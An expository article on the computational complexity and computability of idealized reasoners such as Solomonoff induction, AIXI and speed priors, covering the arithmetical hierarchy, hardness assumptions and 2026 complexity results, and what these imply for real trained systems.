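# Computational Complexity of Idealized Reasoners and Its Relevance to Real AI Systems

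## Ideal reasoners and how their cost is measured

An idealized reasoner is a mathematically defined predictor or agent whose definition sets no practical limit on computing time or memory. Researchers use such definitions to state what correct reasoning would be. They then work out how close a real machine could come to it, using computability theory, the study of what programs can calculate at all, and complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a calculation needs.

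This order separates the difficulty of specifying what a program should compute from the difficulty of computing it, since the two are easy to confuse. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, begin by supposing infinite computing power. Chess, go and backgammon then become trivial, because a program can expand the whole game tree and read off the best move. Predicting the stock market, driving a car and babysitting still seem difficult, because extra computing power doesn't help until someone can say what the program should compute. An ideal specifies what to compute and leaves the question of computing resources for later.

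There are four main examples of idealized reasoning. Solomonoff induction predicts the next item in a sequence by considering every program that could have produced the data so far and giving shorter programs more weight. AIXI extends this weighting to an agent, which picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against them at limited risk. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, which lets a reasoner model others as powerful as itself.

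### Programs, halting and shortest descriptions

A program is a finite string of bits that a machine follows as instructions. A universal machine takes the text of any program together with an input and runs that program on that input. Ordinary computers are universal machines except that their memory is finite. Since a program is itself a string, a program can take another program, or its own text, as input.

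That last possibility leads to the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the run ever ends. No program can do this in every case. Suppose a program H could. Then we could write a program D that reads the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. D then loops forever if p would halt, and stops if p would not. Given its own text, D halts exactly if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. The proof relies on no unproved assumption, and it holds however fast the hardware is.

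The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has a very short program. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Switching to a different universal machine changes the complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one machine's language to the other's.

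No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, stop at the first with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. That program might be a few thousand bits long, but it would print a string that, by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print.

### Levels of computability

A quantity is computable if a program that always halts can calculate it to any requested accuracy. The square root of 2 is computable because a program can take the number of digits wanted, calculate them and stop.

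A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce guesses that never decrease and that converge to the right value. One example is the function that equals 1 if a given program halts and 0 if it does not. The guess starts at 0 and changes to 1 if the program halts when run. The guess is eventually correct in every case, but somebody looking at a 0 cannot tell whether it is final. Kolmogorov complexity is upper semicomputable, which means the guesses never increase. They come from a search that tries more and more programs, runs each for longer and longer, and lowers the guess whenever it finds a shorter description.

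A function is limit computable if a program can produce guesses that converge to its value, even if they move both up and down. For example, a program can guess whether exactly one of two other programs halts by running both. Its guess starts at "no", changes to "yes" when one of them halts, and returns to "no" if the other halts too. The guess changes at most twice, but no algorithm can always tell whether it will change again. Formally, $f$ is limit computable if some computable function $\phi$ satisfies $\lim_{k\to\infty}\phi(x,k)=f(x)$. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, describe $\phi$ as an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any step $k$ to get a preliminary answer.

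They propose limit computability as the minimum requirement for any ideal of a perfect agent, arguing that an ideal no ordinary machine can approach is useless as a guide to practice. The requirement is weak because it sets no speed of convergence. An ideal can meet it and still need longer than the age of the universe to produce a first useful guess.

The arithmetical hierarchy puts these levels on one scale by counting the alternating "there exists" ($\exists$) and "for all" ($\forall$) quantifiers needed to define a problem from a relation that a program can check. A problem is in $\Sigma^0_n$ if it can be defined with $n$ alternating quantifiers beginning with "there exists", and in $\Pi^0_n$ if they begin with "for all". It is in $\Delta^0_n$ if it is in both.

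| Level | Form of the definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta^0_1$ | a program settles every case | the number n is prime |
| $\Sigma^0_1$ | $\exists$ | program p halts (there exists a step at which it stops) |
| $\Pi^0_1$ | $\forall$ | program p never halts |
| $\Delta^0_2$ | both $\exists\forall$ and $\forall\exists$ | exactly one of programs p and q halts |
| $\Sigma^0_2$ | $\exists\forall$ | p halts on only finitely many inputs |
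| $\Pi^0_2$ | $\forall\exists$ | p halts on every input |
| $\Delta^0_3$ | both $\exists\forall\exists$ and $\forall\exists\forall$ | exactly one of p and q halts on every input |

A numerical function's place on the scale depends on the question "is $f(x)$ greater than $q$?", where $q$ can be any fraction. The function is computable if that question is in $\Delta^0_1$, lower semicomputable if it is in $\Sigma^0_1$, and limit computable if it is in $\Delta^0_2$. Above $\Delta^0_2$, an ordinary machine cannot converge on the answer without a halting oracle, an imaginary component that solves the halting problem. Leike and Hutter show that exact AIXI lies above $\Delta^0_2$, within $\Delta^0_3$, while a version of AIXI that may fall slightly short of the best possible value lies inside $\Delta^0_2$.

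### Feasible and infeasible problems

Every problem in $\Delta^0_1$ is solvable in principle, but many are impractical to solve. Complexity theorists therefore divide computable problems further by how the time or memory they require grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps for an input of size $n$ grows no faster than $n^k$ for some constant $k$. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, uses factoring as an example because finding the prime factors of a big number is difficult, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

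The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives another in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Somebody at Facebook wants to find 300 users who are all friends with one another, which graph theorists call a clique. Checking a proposed group is quick, but nobody knows a way to find a clique that is significantly faster than trying all the groups, and there are far too many groups to try.

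PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a program can try candidate solutions one after another and reuse the same memory for each.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. The standard example is a network in which each point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the network consists of paths and loops. Given a point where a path starts, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. Following the arrows always leads to one, because the path is finite. But a short program can describe a network with exponentially many points, and the path may pass through most of them. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a game (a set of strategies from which no player gains much by deviating alone) is a problem of this kind, and so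 is finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous function.

Theorists compare problems by reduction, an efficient translation of any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Clique is NP-complete, as are tens of thousands of other problems, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. The same terms apply in the arithmetical hierarchy, where the translation only has to be computable.

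Small changes to a planning problem can make it much harder. Leike and Hutter collect results showing that planning is P-complete for an agent that always sees the full state of a known, finite world. If the agent sees only part of the state, deciding whether some plan beats a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. Without the step limit, no program can solve the problem in every case.

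### How much rests on assumption

The theorems about halting and the arithmetical hierarchy are unconditional, but most claims that a computable problem is infeasible are conditional, with the form "if P is not equal to NP, then this problem has no fast algorithm". In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow explained that the field relied on hardness assumptions because it lacked the tools to prove strong lower bounds outright. He named the strong exponential-time hypothesis and the unique games conjecture among the bolder assumptions, and thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them soon.

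Both were resolved in October 2026, in opposite directions. The exponential-time hypothesis states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on $n$ variables, for some fixed $c>0$. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "this or this or this". OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, and with it the strong version, using an algorithm whose running time Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports as about $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation. Hardness results that relied on the hypothesis have lost that support, though they may still be true. For instance, the new algorithm does not speed up the travelling salesman problem, where the best method still takes roughly $2^n$ steps.

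The unique games conjecture, by contrast, has been proved. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) listed the proof among other results on October 7. Hardness results that used to assume the conjecture now assume only that P differs from NP.

Whether P equals NP was still an open question on December 3, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, though most researchers believe the two classes differ. The nearest recent result is a proof that VP differs from VNP, two algebraic counterparts of P and NP, which Anthropic and OpenAI released separately on November 23. It shows that polynomial-size circuits that only add and multiply cannot compute the permanent, a function of a matrix. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result does not carry over to P and NP because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones and the proof supplies no technique for general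 computation.

Experts disagree about how soon a proof that P ≠ NP might come. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says he lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after the algebraic proof. He would not rule out a full proof within days or months. Fortnow is just as convinced that the classes differ, but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

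### What a hardness result covers

Even an unconditional proof that an NP-hard problem is infeasible would show only that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, because NP-hardness is a worst-case notion. Average-case hardness, a much stronger property, means difficulty on typical inputs drawn from a stated distribution. For example, a random whole number often has an easily found factor, since half of all whole numbers are even, but the product of two large random primes offers no such shortcut. Cryptographers need average-case hardness because a cipher must resist attack for typical keys. Their assumptions can also fail. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report a warning from US agencies that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The inputs to a trained system are whatever its users send, which need not be the worst cases.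 Fortnow accordingly allows that P could differ from NP while neural networks work well on the problems people care about.

Exact and approximate solutions also differ in difficulty. For AIXI, accepting slightly less than the optimal value moves the agent down one level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Approximation does not always help this much. The vertex cover problem is to find the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. A simple algorithm finds a set at most twice the minimum size, but the unique games proof implies that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

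P and NP also describe uniform computation, in which one fixed program handles inputs of every size. Non-uniform computation allows a separate circuit for each size and ignores the computation needed to find it, so it can solve some problems that no program can. For example, suppose the input is a row of $n$ ones and the question is whether the $n$-th program in some list halts. The answer for each $n$ is a single bit, so a circuit with the right bit built in solves the problem for that size, although no program can produce all those circuits. A neural network with a fixed input length resembles the circuit for a single input size, and non-uniform measures omit the computation used to find its weights during training. TC0, the class of constant-depth circuits that theorists use to bound what transformers can compute, is often defined in this non-uniform way.

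Finally, a problem's complexity is the amount of computation the best possible algorithm needs, which may be far less than the best known algorithm needs. Finding a faster algorithm therefore doesn't make the problem itself easier. For decades, the fastest deterministic algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, took very slightly more than linear time. Aaronson reports that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm in November 2026.

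A better growth rate also doesn't guarantee a usable program. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm does anything more than try every possibility. For the version that attains the main bound, the input must have $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, so the algorithm is exhaustive search on any input that a computer could store.

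### Constraint and prediction

One question about each ideal is whether a result about the computation it requires constrains real systems by ruling out something they might otherwise do. The halting theorem rules out a trained network of any size that correctly decides halting for all programs. A worst-case bound constrains only a system that has to be right on every input, and a bound on exact solutions places little constraint on one that may be slightly wrong.

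The other question is whether we can predict what a trained system will do from what a perfect reasoner would do. Chess shows that the two questions can have different answers. No computer can expand the full game tree, but chess programs still play far better than any human, so the computation that perfect play requires does little to limit how strong a program can be. Perfect play is a good guide to what a strong program will do when there is a forced mate in two, but it is no guide in the opening position, where nobody knows what perfect play is.

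## Solomonoff induction, prediction by weighing every program

Ray Solomonoff proposed his method of prediction in 1964, and Leonid Levin gave it a rigorous form a few years later. The method's weighting of programs is difficult to compute, and this difficulty carries over to AIXI. The sequences below consist of bits, which can encode any data.

### The Solomonoff prior

Imagine a universal machine that reads its program one bit at a time and writes its output one bit at a time, without ever erasing anything. A coin toss decides each bit of the program. The Solomonoff prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string $x$. A particular program $p$ of length $|p|$ comes up with probability $2^{-|p|}$, so

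$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|}$$

where $U(p)$ is the output of the machine on program $p$. Solomonoff (2008), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, avoids double counting by including a program only if it needs its last bit, meaning that without that bit the output would not yet begin with $x$. A program that is ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times its weight.

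The predicted probability that the next bit is $b$ is $M(b\mid x)=M(xb)/M(x)$, the share of the total weight that belongs to programs whose output continues $x$ with $b$.

For example, suppose the bits so far are 0101. On a universal machine, infinitely many programs produce output that starts with these bits, but to keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only four.

| Program | Length | Weight | Next bit |
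|---|---|---|---|
| write 01 over and over | 5 bits | 16/512 | 0 |
| write 0101, then zeros forever | 9 bits | 1/512 | 0 |
| write 0101, then ones forever | 9 bits | 1/512 | 1 |
| write 0101, then run forever and write nothing | 8 bits | 2/512 | none |

The total weight is 20/512, of which 17/512 belongs to programs that write 0 next and 1/512 to the program that writes 1. The probability of a 0 is 17/20, or 85%, and the probability of a 1 is 5%. The missing 10% belongs to the program that stalls. Because of such programs, $M$ is only a semimeasure, meaning the probabilities of the possible continuations can add up to less than one. Solomonoff rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to one, which raises the probability of a 0 to 17/18, or about 94%. If the next two bits are 0 and 1, only the first program still fits the data, and the prediction becomes certain.

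An equivalent definition averages over probability distributions instead of programs. It gives a positive weight to every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, with more weight for those with shorter descriptions. This form makes clear that the method also covers random sources, such as a biased coin.

### How quickly the predictions improve

Let $\mu$ be the true source of the data, which can be any computable probability distribution over sequences, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length in bits of its shortest description. Solomonoff's convergence theorem limits the total error that $M$ makes on data from $\mu$. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state it for the rescaled predictions in a form equivalent to

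$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln\sqrt2+O(1)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before position $t$, and $O(1)$ for a constant that does not depend on the source.

Since $\ln\sqrt2$ is about 0.347, a source with a 1,000-bit description gives a total expected squared error of at most about 347 over an endless sequence. Over the first million bits, the average squared error is at most 0.000347, for a typical error of about two percentage points. Predictions wrong by 50 percentage points or more each add at least 0.25 to the total, so the expected number of them is below 1,400, however long the sequence runs. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds up the errors for both symbols instead of one, which doubles the limit to $K(\mu)\ln 2$, or about 693.

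The proof uses the fact that $\mu$ is one of the distributions in the average, so $M(x)$ is never less than about $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times $\mu(x)$. A predictor's loss on each bit is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that bit. The total loss of $M$ can therefore exceed that of $\mu$ by at most about $K(\mu)$ bits. The expected squared error at each step is at most half the expected excess loss, measured in natural logarithms. For the 1,000-bit source, the total expected squared error is therefore at most about $1{,}000\times\ln 2\times\tfrac12\approx 347$.

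If the source is deterministic, the same reasoning limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose we always guess the bit that $M$ makes more likely. Each wrong guess means that $M$ gave the correct bit a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the whole sequence at least halves. A 1,000-bit program keeps that probability above about $2^{-1000}$, which allows at most about 1,000 wrong guesses. No predictor could do much better on all such sequences. For any predictor, we can build a sequence whose first 1,000 bits are each the opposite of its guess and whose remaining bits are all zeros, and a program of little more than 1,000 bits can generate it. For random sources, Leike and Hutter cite Hutter's result that if a predictor using the source's true probabilities makes $E$ errors, $M$ makes at most $E+O(\sqrt E)$.

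Solomonoff induction thus needs very little data, but the limit on its errors depends on the complexity of the whole source. Solomonoff gives the example of a system that has answered many algebra questions and suddenly receives questions about linguistics. Its errors rise, which the theorem allows because a source that covers both subjects has a longer description than one that covers algebra alone.

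A simple rule inside complicated data is also a problem for Solomonoff induction. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is short, but a realistic distribution over films has a very long description, and the error bound in the convergence theorem grows with the length of both. They then studied the errors on the predictable bits alone. In a sequence where every bit occurs twice, such as 001100001100, every second bit is a copy of the one before. The error on the copies tends to zero, but they proved that the sum of these errors can be infinite. The sequences for which this happens are all uncomputable, and a computable source has probability zero of producing any of them. The sum of the squared errors is always finite, but their general upper bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the rule. For rules that classify inputs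 within a fixed time limit, they found a bound that grows roughly as the cube of the rule's length.

The choice of universal machine matters too, because it can change $K(\mu)$ by a constant that may be larger than any amount of data we will ever have. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that two versions of the prior can assign very different probabilities to the same string. Solomonoff treated the choice as an opportunity for researchers to build background knowledge into the machine by giving short codes to concepts that are likely to be useful.

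### No computable predictor learns every computable sequence

$M$ eventually predicts every computable sequence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no program can do this. He was criticizing the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. Putnam required such a method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he showed that no method of Carnap's kind can meet both requirements.

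The proof is a diagonal argument like the one for the halting problem. Given any computable predictor $p$, we can write a program that starts with the empty string and repeatedly runs $p$ on the bits so far, each time outputting whichever next bit $p$ gives the lower probability. The resulting infinite sequence is computable because the program consists of $p$ and a few extra instructions. But $p$ never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it predicts this sequence no better than a coin toss.

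The sequence that defeats a predictor can be simple. If $p$ always predicts that the last bit will repeat, the construction produces 010101 and so on. We could add a rule to $p$ for alternating bits, but the improved predictor would fail on some other sequence.

Leike and Hutter use the same construction to show that $M$ is not computable. If $M$ were computable, a program of some length $k$ would output the sequence built against $M$, so $M$ would give every initial segment of that sequence a probability of at least about $2^{-k}$. But by construction each new bit at least halves the probability, so after $t$ bits it is at most $2^{-t}$. This contradicts the lower bound once $t$ is sufficiently larger than $k$.

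Carnap objected that Putnam had asked for too much. One of Putnam's examples was a law that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He wanted to consider only laws in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. Putnam thought that ordinary science escaped his argument, because scientists propose hypotheses and keep the first one that the data have not refuted. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, answers that this procedure finds only hypotheses that somebody proposes. Any computable way of proposing them also fails on some computable sequence.

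Carnap's restriction avoids the contradiction, but a much weaker one is enough. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) constructs a computable predictor whose average loss on every sequence approaches or beats that of each primitive-recursive forecaster. These forecasters are programs that fix the number of repetitions of each loop before it starts, so they always halt. The predictor works through a list of them, adding new ones at set times and giving more weight to those that have done well. The same method works for any class of always-halting predictors that a program can list and run. It does not extend to all computable predictors that always halt, because no program can list exactly those. Primitive-recursive forecasters can still take astronomically long to run, so Leshem's predictor is not practical either.

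*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that the gap between a single computable predictor and the full universal average grows in proportion to the number of predictions. This still allows a good approximation over a fixed number of steps or for a restricted class of sources.

### How far the prior is from computable

$M$ is not computable, but it is lower semicomputable. A program can run all other programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time, and add $2^{-|p|}$ to its estimate of $M(x)$ whenever a program $p$ finishes writing $x$. The estimate never falls, and it converges to $M(x)$.

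The predictions are harder to compute than the prior because each one is a ratio of two such estimates. As both rise, the ratio can move in either direction. In the example with 0101, suppose the search first finds the program that continues with ones. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 100%. When the search finds the program that repeats 01, the estimate drops to 1/17, or about 6%, and after all four programs it is 5%. Suppose there is also a fifth program, 5 bits long, that computes for a trillion steps before it writes 01011. Once it does, the estimate rises to 17/36, or about 47%.

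The predictions are therefore limit computable but not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg proves the second point with another diagonal argument. Suppose a program could approximate the predictions from below. Another program could then write ones until it confirmed that $M$ gave the next 1 a probability above one half, write a zero instead, and repeat this forever. Each run of ones would end, because $M$ gives the next 1 a probability above one half after a long enough run. The sequence would be computable, yet $M$ would give every zero a probability below one half, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

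A program that stops writing cannot produce an endless sequence, so it seems natural to leave such programs out. The variant $\overline{M}$ does this by mixing only over programs with infinite output. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places the original mixture and $\overline{M}$ in the arithmetical hierarchy, along with the versions of each rescaled to add up to one.

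| Version | Probability of a string | Prediction of what follows |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | lower semicomputable, not computable | limit computable |
| $M$, rescaled | limit computable | limit computable |
| $\overline{M}$ | in $\Pi^0_2$, not limit computable | in $\Delta^0_3$, not limit computable |
| $\overline{M}$, rescaled | in $\Delta^0_3$, not limit computable | in $\Delta^0_3$, not limit computable |

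$\overline{M}$ is harder because a program has infinite output only if, for every number $n$, there exists a step by which it has written $n$ bits. This condition has the same "for all, there exists" form as halting on every input. Running a program for a finite time cannot settle whether its output is infinite, because it may stop writing after a million bits or resume after a year without output.

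Leike and Hutter turn this into a proof by designing a universal machine. For each $n$, the machine has a code of $n+2$ bits that makes it write a marker of $n+1$ ones and a zero. It then works through a $\Pi^0_2$ problem, for example by running the $n$-th program on one input after another and writing a zero whenever a run halts. The output is infinite exactly if the $n$-th program halts on every input. The machine runs all other programs in two versions, one with the output bits flipped, so they contribute equally to the marker and to the marker with its bits flipped. These two strings therefore have different probabilities under $\overline{M}$ only if the $n$-th program halts on every input. A program that could approximate $\overline{M}$ in the limit would settle that question in the limit, which is impossible. Leike and Hutter prove the result for machines of this design and do not claim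 it for every universal machine.

Solomonoff's rescaling is therefore the less computationally demanding way to handle the missing probability. It keeps the predictions limit computable, and the rescaled version predicts at least as well as the original.

### Why limit computability gives no stopping rule

Anyone who uses a limit-computable predictor must eventually stop the calculation and act on the current estimate. In the example, the estimate of 5% would have looked stable for a trillion steps before it rose to 47%. To know that the estimate was final, we would have to rule out every short program that might still write 0101, which would require solving the halting problem. More computing time does not guarantee a better estimate, since the next change may be in the wrong direction.

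Sterkenburg shows that this is a problem for any stopping rule. If the rule is computable, then the rule and the approximation together form a computable predictor, which fails on some computable sequence by the diagonal argument. If the rule is not computable, we have no usable method. Moving up the arithmetical hierarchy does not yield a universal predictor either, because with a halting oracle the diagonal argument also applies to limit-computable predictors, and it repeats at each higher level.

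This weakens the common view of Solomonoff induction as a gold standard that practical methods approximate. The main reason to regard $M$ as ideal is the convergence theorem, but no computable approximation keeps the guarantee of success on all computable sources. Sterkenburg adds that we learn little about a method by calling it an approximation, because any computable predictor is one for some choice of universal machine and time limit. He concludes that it is more useful to ask which kinds of data a method's built-in assumptions suit. Versions with an explicit time limit do have guarantees, but for smaller classes of sources.

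### How complex a general predictor must be

No program can learn every computable sequence, so a natural next goal is to learn all the simple ones. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, worked out how long a program must be to do this. He counts a sequence as learned if every prediction is correct from some point on, and he places no limit on the predictor's computing time, memory or data.

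Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to $n$ must have a complexity of at least about $n$. The proof uses the diagonal argument, which shows that every predictor $p$ fails to learn some sequence whose program is only a constant number of bits longer than $p$. If $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, that sequence must have a complexity above $n$, so $p$ cannot be much shorter than $n$ bits.

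Predictors of about this size do exist. Let $h$ be the number of programs of at most $n$ bits that have infinite output. A predictor that stores $h$ can run all programs of at most $n$ bits until $h$ of them have written enough output, then follow one that agrees with the data. Storing $h$ takes about $n$ bits, plus a small term that grows with the logarithm of $n$. But no program can calculate $h$ for every $n$, so we have no general way to build these predictors. Legg also proved that, beyond some $n$, a given formal system of mathematics cannot prove that any specific predictor learns all sequences up to complexity $n$. He estimates that this threshold is around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems.

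The theorem rules out a short program that learns every sequence up to a high level of complexity, but a short program can still learn many complex sequences. For example, a program that always predicts 0 eventually succeeds on any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, even if it starts with a billion random bits. The theorem also does not limit long programs. A large neural network counts as a long program because its description includes its weights, which hold information from its training data.

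The theorem also depends on sequences that are extremely slow to compute. Legg describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program writes the $n$-th bit within $2^n$ steps, for all large enough $n$. Before predicting bit $n+1$, it runs every program of at most $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and follows the first one that matches the data. The limit for the hundredth bit is $2^{100}$ steps, or about $10^{30}$, so the predictor can learn any sequence that a physical computer could keep generating at a steady rate. Only sequences that exceed the limit force a predictor to be long, and Legg notes that any faster-growing computable limit would work as well.

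The short predictor is impractical because of its running time. After 100 bits, it must run about $2^{101}$ programs for $2^{101}$ steps each, or roughly $10^{61}$ steps for one prediction. Legg points out that the diagonal argument still applies when complexity includes computing time, because flipping a predicted bit takes almost no time. A predictor with limited time per bit therefore fails on some sequence that takes only slightly more time per bit to generate than the predictor takes to run.

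## Solomonoff induction with a time limit, and its link to cryptography

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable because it counts every program that fits the data, however long it takes to run. If each program gets only a limited share of computing time, the calculation always ends. Levin search, Hutter's "fastest algorithm" and Schmidhuber's speed prior all work this way, but their running time grows exponentially with the length of the program or proof they have to find. A fast method that worked for every efficiently generated source would break modern encryption, so most researchers believe none exists.

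### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin's 1973 method solves problems whose answers are quick to check. The task is to find some $y$ with $g(y)=x$, given a target $x$ and a function $g$ that is easy to calculate. Factoring has this form, with multiplication as $g$. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the search, which runs all programs in parallel and gives each program $p$ a share $2^{-l(p)}$ of the computing time, where $l(p)$ is the program's length in bits. Whenever a program outputs a candidate $y$, the search calculates $g(y)$ and stops if the result is $x$.

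A single processor can do this in phases. In phase $i$, it runs every program shorter than $i$ bits from the beginning for $2^{i-l(p)}$ steps. A 3-bit program gets 2 steps in phase 4, 4 steps in phase 5 and 128 steps in phase 10. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so restarting the programs adds little to the total time.

If some program $p$ of length $l(p)$ bits finds and checks an answer in $t$ steps, Levin search finds an answer within about $2^{l(p)}\cdot t$ steps without being given $p$. The factor $2^{l(p)}$ does not depend on the input, so the search time grows no faster with input size than the running time of the best program. But the factor is about a million for a 20-bit program and $10^{30}$ for a 100-bit program, and most useful programs have thousands of bits.

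The base-2 logarithm of $2^{l(p)}t$ is $l(p)+\log_2 t$, where $l(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits and $t$ is its running time. A string's Kt complexity is the smallest value of this sum over all programs that output the string. Adding one bit to the program increases the sum as much as doubling the running time.

The minimum length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, measures Kt with a language model in place of the universal machine. A prompt serves as the program, and its length is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. The list Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro has a short description in this language, "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". A program for a bare Turing machine would also have to include the geographic data. Hernández-Orallo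 used a 14-billion-parameter model to set the difficulty of his test items, then gave the items to twelve language models. The rank correlation between an item's Kt and the models' success was −0.79. The amount of search a problem requires, measured in a suitable language, is therefore a fairly good guide to which problems trained models fail, although these models do not run Levin's search.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

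Levin search fails if there is no quick way to check an answer. Hutter replaced the check with a mathematical proof. His algorithm starts from any program $p^*$ that solves the problem correctly, however slowly, and runs three processes side by side:

1. A tenth of the computing time goes to listing all proofs in a formal system. Whenever a proof shows that some program $p$ always gives the same answers as $p^*$ and runs within a time bound $t_p$, the process adds $p$ and $t_p$ to a list.
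2. Another tenth goes to calculating these time bounds for the current input and keeping track of the program with the smallest one.
3. The remaining 80% goes to running the best program found so far, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each new round switches to a better program if the list now has one, and the algorithm stops when a run finishes.

For every program $p$ that has such a proof, the total time on input $x$ is at most

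$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p$$

Here $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the bound, and it is usually tiny compared with the bound itself. On large inputs, the algorithm is therefore at most about five times slower than the best provable bound. The constant $c_p$ covers the search for the proof and grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length. Even for a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, Hutter's formula puts $c_p$ at more than $10^{302}$ steps.

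Hutter illustrated his algorithm with matrix multiplication. In 2002 nobody knew how fast it could be, but his algorithm would match any provably faster method on large enough matrices. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI has now proved that the best possible exponent is 9/4. In theory, Hutter's algorithm therefore attained this exponent more than two decades before anyone knew another method that did. But nobody could ever store a matrix large enough to show the difference. Hutter presented his result partly as a warning that ignoring constant factors can be very misleading. He used a similar construction in AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI.

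### The speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber applied Levin's schedule to prediction in 2002. His speed prior gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it together with a simpler variant of their own,

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

where the sum covers the programs that output $x$ and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to do so. This is the Solomonoff prior with each program's weight divided by its running time. Schmidhuber's version, $S_{\text{Fast}}$, is the same sum with $2^{-2|p|}$ in place of $2^{-|p|}$, up to a constant factor.

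Dividing by the running time gives a stopping rule, which Solomonoff induction lacks. In the earlier example with 0101, one 5-bit program upset the prediction after a trillion steps. Under $S_{Kt}$, its weight is a trillion times smaller. If an equally short program finishes within a hundred steps, the slow program changes the prediction by less than one part in a billion. More generally, after $k$ phases of the schedule, the remaining phases can add at most $2^{-k}$ to $S_{\text{Fast}}(x)$ and at most $2/(k+1)$ to $S_{Kt}(x)$. The calculation can stop once that remainder is small compared with the total so far.

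The predictions remain good. Suppose a 1,000-bit program writes the first $n$ bits of a sequence in $n^3$ steps. Then $S_{Kt}$ gives those bits a probability of at least $2^{-1000}/n^3$. As before, this limits the number of wrong guesses to $1{,}000+3\log_2 n$, which is about 1,060 for the first million bits, compared with about 1,000 for the Solomonoff prior.

| | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
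| Time to calculate, for any string of $n$ bits | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time on a sequence that some program generates in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |
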